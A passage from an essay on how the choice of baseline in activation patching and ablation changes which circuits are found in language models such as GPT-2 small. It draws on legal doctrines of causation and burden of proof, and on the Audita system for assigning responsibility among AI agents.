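A circuit can change between two experiments even if the baseline stays the same. Unless researchers know how much it changes with the same baseline, they can't tell whether a new baseline had any effect.

Part of the variation comes from the prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small and found that it typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With a quicker estimate based on gradients, the variation was often larger than the average. Averaging over prompts reduces this variation, but the search then either keeps or discards each edge, so a small shift in an edge's average can move it in or out of the circuit.

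Across their three models and three tasks, circuits from resampled prompts had an average overlap of 0.56. The average was 0.79 when they generated new datasets of the same kind and 0.80 when they reworded the prompts. They tentatively suggest that researchers should call a circuit stable only if the overlap after resampling is above 0.8. One of the eight combinations of model and task in their resampling results met that standard.

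Circuits also differ because of the search itself. Senthil Kumar ran the main experiments with three random seeds, keeping the model and data the same. For name completion in Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits had between 8 and 267 edges. The typical pair of name-completion circuits had an overlap of 0.53, but 93% of the smaller circuit's edges were also in the larger one. As on the date task, much of the difference came from where the search stopped.

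The order in which edges are removed matters even more. When Senthil Kumar removed edges in random order instead of starting with the least important, the circuits were typically 50 times as large. Even with the better order, one final circuit had 12 edges although 3 of them were enough. A circuit's size therefore depends partly on the search, whatever the baseline.

Two search methods can also disagree on the same prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for one task, when made of heads and MLPs, overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. This reflects more than a difference in search, because RelP estimates the effect of restoring an activation in the paired run, while EAP-IG averages its estimates along a path between the two runs. Removing and restoring a component can give very different results,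 as with head 8.6 in the name-completion circuit.

There may also be no single right circuit. Senthil Kumar cites *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) for the point that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour equally well. This could happen with duplicate components, since a slight change in the prompts or the order of testing could change which of the two a search keeps.

An analysis may find different circuits because the network contains several adequate ones or because the estimates are noisy. Méloux and colleagues distinguish these explanations, and their results are consistent with both. Collecting more prompts should help with noise, but it won't reveal which of several adequate circuits is correct. In either case, a researcher who changes the baseline once and gets a different circuit has not yet shown that the baseline was responsible.

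### Which kinds of finding held up

Broad comparisons held up best when the baseline changed. Neuron circuits were more specific than circuits of attention heads and MLPs whether the baseline was zeros or averages, with two search methods and in all five models.

Rankings held up moderately well. In Li and Janson's tests on GPT-2 small, every baseline except zero produced a ranking of components similar to the one from paired inputs. The pilot on reasoning heads suggests that a ranking of two groups is more likely to change with the baseline when their effects are similar.

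The measured damage from an ablation and the number of edges in a circuit both changed with the baseline. The damage measured for one model's neuron circuits grew by more than half when averages replaced zeros, and a circuit for the date task went from 28 edges to 16. A claim that a behaviour needs only three edges is incomplete unless it states what values the other edges carried.

The evidence is mixed on whether a circuit keeps the same edges when the baseline changes. Changing the baseline often added or removed edges around a shared core, but on name completion it replaced most of a very small circuit. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on the date task in GPT-2 small, they got 330 circuits that used only 464 of the network's 32,491 possible edges. One edge appeared in 91.5% of the circuits. The selection of edges was therefore far from arbitrary, although any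 particular circuit contained many edges that another would have left out.

Findings about mechanism are the hardest to judge, because none of these studies determined what each component does under more than one baseline. The name-completion circuit offers an indirect check. Wang and colleagues identified its 26 heads using activations averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Senthil Kumar searched the unmodified GPT-2 small using activations from individual paired sentences, and typically found a circuit of 61 heads that included 25 of the 26. A random choice of 61 heads would include about 11. The trained version of the model had a circuit of 24 heads, 17 of them among Wang and colleagues' 26.

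This agreement is encouraging, but the two baselines have a lot in common. Senthil Kumar's paired sentences replace the repeated name with a third one, so these sentences also contain three different names. The paired baseline substitutes a single activation instead of an average, but both baselines compare a sentence that repeats a name with one that doesn't.

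## Who must justify the baseline

The choice of baseline needs defending only when a finding doesn't hold under every reasonable baseline. Someone then has to explain why one baseline is better than the others. Courts have rules about who must do this and what counts as a good enough reason.

### A default with exceptions

Teng argues that English courts by default compare the claimant's position with what it would have been without the wrong. Either side can bring evidence about what would have happened. A court can use a different comparison, but it needs a reason.

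Suppose someone wrongfully deprives a gambler of £1,000, and the evidence shows that he would have lost it at a casino the same night. Under the default, the gambler has lost nothing. If the court instead assumed that he would have kept the money, it would award him £1,000. Teng accepts that the law could make such an assumption, but only for a reason specific to that kind of case. Uncertainty about what the gambler would have done isn't enough, because it is present in every imagined case and is therefore an argument against the default itself, not for an exception to it.

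The UK Supreme Court's *R (Hemmati and others) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2019) is an example of an exception. Five people entered the UK illegally and claimed asylum, and the government detained them while arranging to send them to other European countries where they had already claimed it. An EU regulation allowed this only if the law set out objective criteria for deciding who was likely to abscond. The government had only a loosely worded policy, so the detention was unlawful.

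According to Weightmans' *Detention damages*, a law firm's note on the case, the government argued that it owed only a token sum because, if it had realised that the policy was unlawful, it would inevitably have found a lawful way to detain the same people. Lord Kitchin replied that it is no answer to say the detention would have been lawful if the law had been different.

He did accept a narrower version of the argument. In an earlier case, officials had not carried out the reviews that their published policy required, but they would have kept the man in detention even if they had done the reviews. A token sum was appropriate in that case because the counterfactual corrected the officials' conduct and kept the rules the same.

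Teng points out that *Hemmati* may not need an exception. To imagine the government changing the law, we also have to imagine that it knew its policy was unlawful, but removing the wrong doesn't give it that knowledge. Teng therefore invents a minister whose advisers tell her she can either detain someone under the existing law, which is probably adequate, or pass a new regulation first to be safe. She relies on the existing law, and the detention turns out to be unlawful. Had she not done so, she would plainly have passed the regulation, so under the default the detainee has lost nothing. Teng thinks an exception is justified here because people need to be able to rely on the law as it stands, and because only the state could escape liability this way.

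It is less clear that courts apply Teng's default to the rest of these cases. *Damages and the essence of false imprisonment*, a case note, interprets *Hemmati* as asking whether officials *could* lawfully have detained someone, regardless of whether they *would* have. The difference matters if an official had the power to detain a man but would have released him after reading his file properly. The man gets full compensation if the court asks what the official would have done, but only a token sum if it asks what the official could lawfully have done.

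### Profits that someone could have made honestly

Courts are stricter with a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee or company director who has undertaken to act loyally for another person. In *Rukhadze*, the dispute over the Georgian businessman's assets, the UK Supreme Court refused to consider whether the defendants could have made the same profits lawfully. Lord Briggs traced the rule back to *Keech v Sandford* (1726), in which a trustee held the lease of a market's profits for a child. When the landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, the trustee renewed it for himself, and the court made him account to the child for his gains.

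The child had lost nothing, because the landlord would never have granted him the lease. If the court had been compensating for loss, the trustee would have had a good defence. But the rule concerns gains, and is meant to remove the temptation to be disloyal. In the words of the UK Supreme Court's summary of *Rukhadze*, an account of profits "is not about compensation for loss".

Lord Burrows reached the same result for a different reason, treating the payment as a remedy for a wrong. He thought it would undermine the duty of loyalty if a fiduciary could keep profits by showing that he might have earned them honestly. He gave the example of an agent who takes a bribe, where it would be absurd to ask whether the employer would have let him keep part of it if he had disclosed it beforehand. He left open whether courts should treat other wrongs differently.

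Teng cites this as the right kind of reasoning because it is tied to the purpose of the particular duty. The same reason does not apply to an ordinary negligence claim, where the court is assessing how much worse off the claimant is. It applies even less to a neural network, where there is no need to deter a component such as an attention head.

### Who has to prove causation

Claimants in negligence bear the burden of proof, so they lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. But they do not have to rule out every other possible cause, as Weigand explains in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* (2019).

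This rule would have defeated the claim in *Summers v. Tice*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1948. Summers was hunting quail with two other men, who both fired at a bird in his direction although they could see him. One pellet hit his lip, and another hit his eye, the injury that accounted for most of the damages. Only one of the guns could have fired the pellet that hit his eye. If both hunters were equally likely to have fired it, the probability for each was 50%, so Summers could not have proved his case against either.

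The court shifted the burden, so that each hunter had to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither did, so both were liable for the whole injury. Justice Carter reasoned that both men had been careless towards Summers and that otherwise both might escape liability. He also said that defendants are usually in a better position to produce evidence. That last reason is weak here, because both men had used 12-gauge shotguns with the same size of shot. The certainty that one of the two careless men had injured Summers is a more persuasive reason.

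The same court, the Supreme Court of California, went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), by four votes to three. According to a summary of the case, *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980)*, the claimants' mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. The daughters alleged that it later gave them cancer, but they could not tell which company had made the pills. The court ruled that each producer pays in proportion to its market share.

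Suppose one company sold 30% of the drug and a woman's damages are $1 million. The company pays her $300,000, which is almost certainly the wrong amount, because it probably made either all of her pills or none. But if 1,000 similar women sue and every company's pills were equally dangerous, the company probably harmed about 300 of them. It then pays about as much in total as it would if each woman knew who made her pills.

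Justice Richardson argued in his dissent in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* that the companies were no more able to disprove causation than the women were to prove it, so shifting the burden guaranteed that the women would win on that issue. This is a fair objection to describing the rule as one about evidence. The rule is easier to defend as a way of making each company pay for roughly the harm it did overall.

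### Not knowing which cause operated

The problem in *Summers* was missing evidence. A recording could have shown whose pellet hit the eye, and the other man would then have been cleared of that injury. Cases of duplicative causes are easy to confuse with *Summers*, but they remain difficult even when no evidence is missing. In Teng's example, two careless hunters fire at the same moment, and one hits the victim in the head while the other hits him in the heart. Either shot would have killed him, so even a perfect video recording would not help us choose between them.

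The distinction affects what "half each" means. If we assign each hunter in *Summers* a 50% chance of having caused the injury, the figure reflects our ignorance, and better evidence would change it to 100% for one and 0% for the other. The equal Shapley values of two duplicate components are a division of credit, which more evidence would not change.

Suppose patching a layer's whole attention output changes the model's answer, but nobody has tested its 12 heads separately. The researcher doesn't know which head was responsible and can try to find out by patching them one at a time. If none of those patches changes the answer, two heads may be duplicates, and repeating the same test more precisely won't identify one of them as the real cause. It would be a mistake to copy *Sindell* by dividing the credit among all 12 heads before running these tests, because the researcher can still get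 the missing evidence.

### A component has no duty

A serious objection to using these legal rules as a model for research is that a component has no duty to supply the baseline. Teng's default doesn't help either, because it depends on a fact about what would have happened otherwise. Given the same input and weights, a head normally produces the same output every time, so there is nothing else it "would have done".

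We can try to replace the duty with the contrast named in the question, the component's typical activity, or the function its developers designed it for. Suppose a chat model refuses a request when the activations of two components, A and B, add up to more than 5. A responds to the topic and B to the wording. A mining student asks how to store explosives safely. A's activation is 4 and B's is 2, so the total is 6 and the model refuses. The table shows what happens if we replace only A's activation.

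| Baseline for A | Value of A | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question about fertiliser | 1 | 3 | Answers |
| The same question about explosives, in more formal wording | 4 | 6 | Refuses |
| A's average over all conversations | 0.5 | 2.5 | Answers |
| A's average over questions about explosives | 4 | 6 | Refuses |
| Designed output, if A should ignore questions about safety | 0 | 2 | Answers |
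| Designed output, if A should respond to any mention of explosives | 4 | 6 | Refuses |

Each approach can make A look responsible or irrelevant, so each still requires a choice. The approaches differ in how easy that choice is to defend.

The contrast in the question is the easiest baseline to defend. If we ask why the model refused this question but answered the one about fertiliser, A explains the difference. Suppose the formal version has a B of 0, so the model answers it. If we ask why the wording mattered, B alone explains the difference. These explanations do not conflict, because they answer different questions. The person asking chooses the contrast, as a claimant does by identifying the careless act. But many people simply ask "Why did the model refuse?", without giving a contrast. Even when they give one, several partner prompts may fit it, as in the name-completion task.

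We can measure a component's typical activity without asking what anyone intended. Jane Stapleton, whom Teng quotes, uses a similar baseline in tort law. She bases damages on the claimant's normal prospects, and treats "normality" as a description that evidence can rebut, not as a standard of good conduct. But typical behaviour is a poor baseline for deciding whether a driver's speed caused an injury. If everyone on a road does 40 mph in a 30 mph zone, comparing a driver with typical traffic clears him however much harm the extra speed did. Mean ablation, which replaces a component's activity with its average, can likewise miss the effect of what the component usually does. The average also depends on the choice of inputs.

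A designed function is the closest substitute for a duty, but using it as the baseline tests only whether a fault in A caused the refusal. If A is supposed to respond to any mention of explosives, it worked as designed, and replacing its activation with the correct one changes nothing, even if A contributed to the refusal. Most components of a language model have no designed function, because developers train the whole network to produce good outputs without specifying what each head should do. The model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit is one exception.

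### Duties for AI agents

Duties are easier to supply when the parts are separate AI agents that send each other instructions. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system for working out which agents were responsible when a group of them causes harm. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. The system also keeps a register of duties, such as a duty to halt a machine in certain conditions.

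After an accident, Audita first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, which rules out preempted causes. It then applies the modified Halpern-Pearl definition to the remaining commands and reruns events with each proposed cause changed, to check that the harm becomes less likely. Du and Chen prove that this method gives the same result as the NESS test in every kind of scenario they study. The system reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately, so it can show that an agent broke a rule but made no difference to the outcome.

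Audita was tested on language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. Three agents proposed answers, and a fourth had a duty to combine them in a specified way. In 95–98% of the failures, both an agent that proposed a wrong answer and the agent that combined the answers were responsible. A language model asked to name the culprit had an average error of 0.589, measured as the total gap between its responsibility scores and the correct ones. Audita's error was 0.159 without access to the right answers, but 0.408 without the duties. The comparison favours Audita because the "correct" scores also took the duties into account.

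Results from a simulated factory are more informative about causation. Two accidents had identical written records, but in one accident a safety lock had stopped the second command from taking effect. Audita told the two apart every time because it checked what had physically happened. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it never blamed anyone, while language models always named a culprit even though the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE".

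Anyone who supplies duties must still choose which ones. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, 69.8% of the culpability findings changed. They conclude that a verdict should always come with the standard used to reach it. They also prove that when agents can make honest mistakes, no standard based only on an agent's own messages and inputs can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every wrong output that caused harm.

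The duties also affect the comparison less than they would in court. Audita's causal model treats each message as either present or absent, so the alternative to sending a command is not sending it. Suppose an agent tells a vehicle to travel at 40 mph where the limit is 30, and the vehicle hits someone it would also have hit at 30. Removing the command prevents the collision, so the command was a cause, and the agent broke a rule by sending it. But the excess speed made no difference. To show that, the model would have to replace the command with one for 30 mph. Duties do determine the comparison for omissions, because the system can't model the agent sending a halt command unless a duty specifies that it should have sent one.

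This approach works between agents because their messages have meanings that people can write rules about. It could extend to a part inside a network if developers trained that part to meet a written specification, but it offers little help with the attention heads of GPT-2 small, which were not trained that way.

### One verdict, or many runs

A court must reach one verdict about an event it cannot repeat. If a speeding driver's liability depends on whether he should have been doing 30 mph or 25, the judge must choose. A researcher can test a model against each candidate baseline and report all the results, over thousands of inputs if necessary, so there is much less need to find the one correct baseline.

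Averaging the results would waste this advantage. In the film-review example, three baselines gave effects of 6, 1 and 2. Their mean is 3, which is not the effect relative to any of the three baselines. Reporting each effect with its baseline is more useful. Averaging over inputs also needs care, because a component may look unimportant on average even if it fully explains a changed answer on one prompt in ten.

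Being able to run many baselines also makes it easier to pick a favourable one. A researcher can rerun a model under several baselines and publish only the best result, whereas a judge in a tort case can't rerun the past. Suppose two groups of heads matter equally, and each comparison between them has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a difference. With five independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false difference is about 23%. Results from different baselines on the same model are usually related, so the real figure would probably be lower, but a reader who sees only the comparison that showed a difference can't allow for the others.

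### Published advice on reporting

Researchers have made several recommendations that bear on these problems.

| Recommendation | Source | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in both directions | Heimersheim and Nanda | Missing a duplicate, or a component that needs a partner |
| Report the interaction | Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Reading a removal effect as the component's own contribution |
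| Swap words instead of adding noise | Zhang and Nanda | Measuring the network's response to an unnatural state |
| Try a range of noise strengths | Méloux and colleagues | Relying on one arbitrary setting |
| Call a circuit stable only if its overlap stays above 0.8 when the prompts are resampled | Méloux and colleagues | Treating an accident of the dataset as a finding |
| State the standard along with the verdict | Du and Chen | Presenting a choice of standard as a fact about causation |

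Most of this advice helps show whether a result is fragile. But a researcher could follow all the advice on patching, noise and resampling and still use a partner prompt that doesn't match the question.

Du and Chen's recommendation comes closest to addressing the missing duty, although they made it about agents. For an ablation, researchers would state the replacement value, the inputs it came from and the question it is meant to answer. Under Teng's demand for reasons, they would also explain any departure from the usual baseline for that kind of question. A field could adopt this practice without agreeing on one default for every experiment.

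Anyone who claims that a component caused a behaviour should normally have to justify the baseline, just as a claimant has to prove causation. A critic who only points out that other baselines exist has not shown that any of them would change the result. If the model's weights are public, the critic can reasonably be expected to test one. If only the developer can run the experiment, the developer should have to test the alternatives, because Justice Carter's point about access to evidence applies more strongly to the developer than it did to the two hunters.
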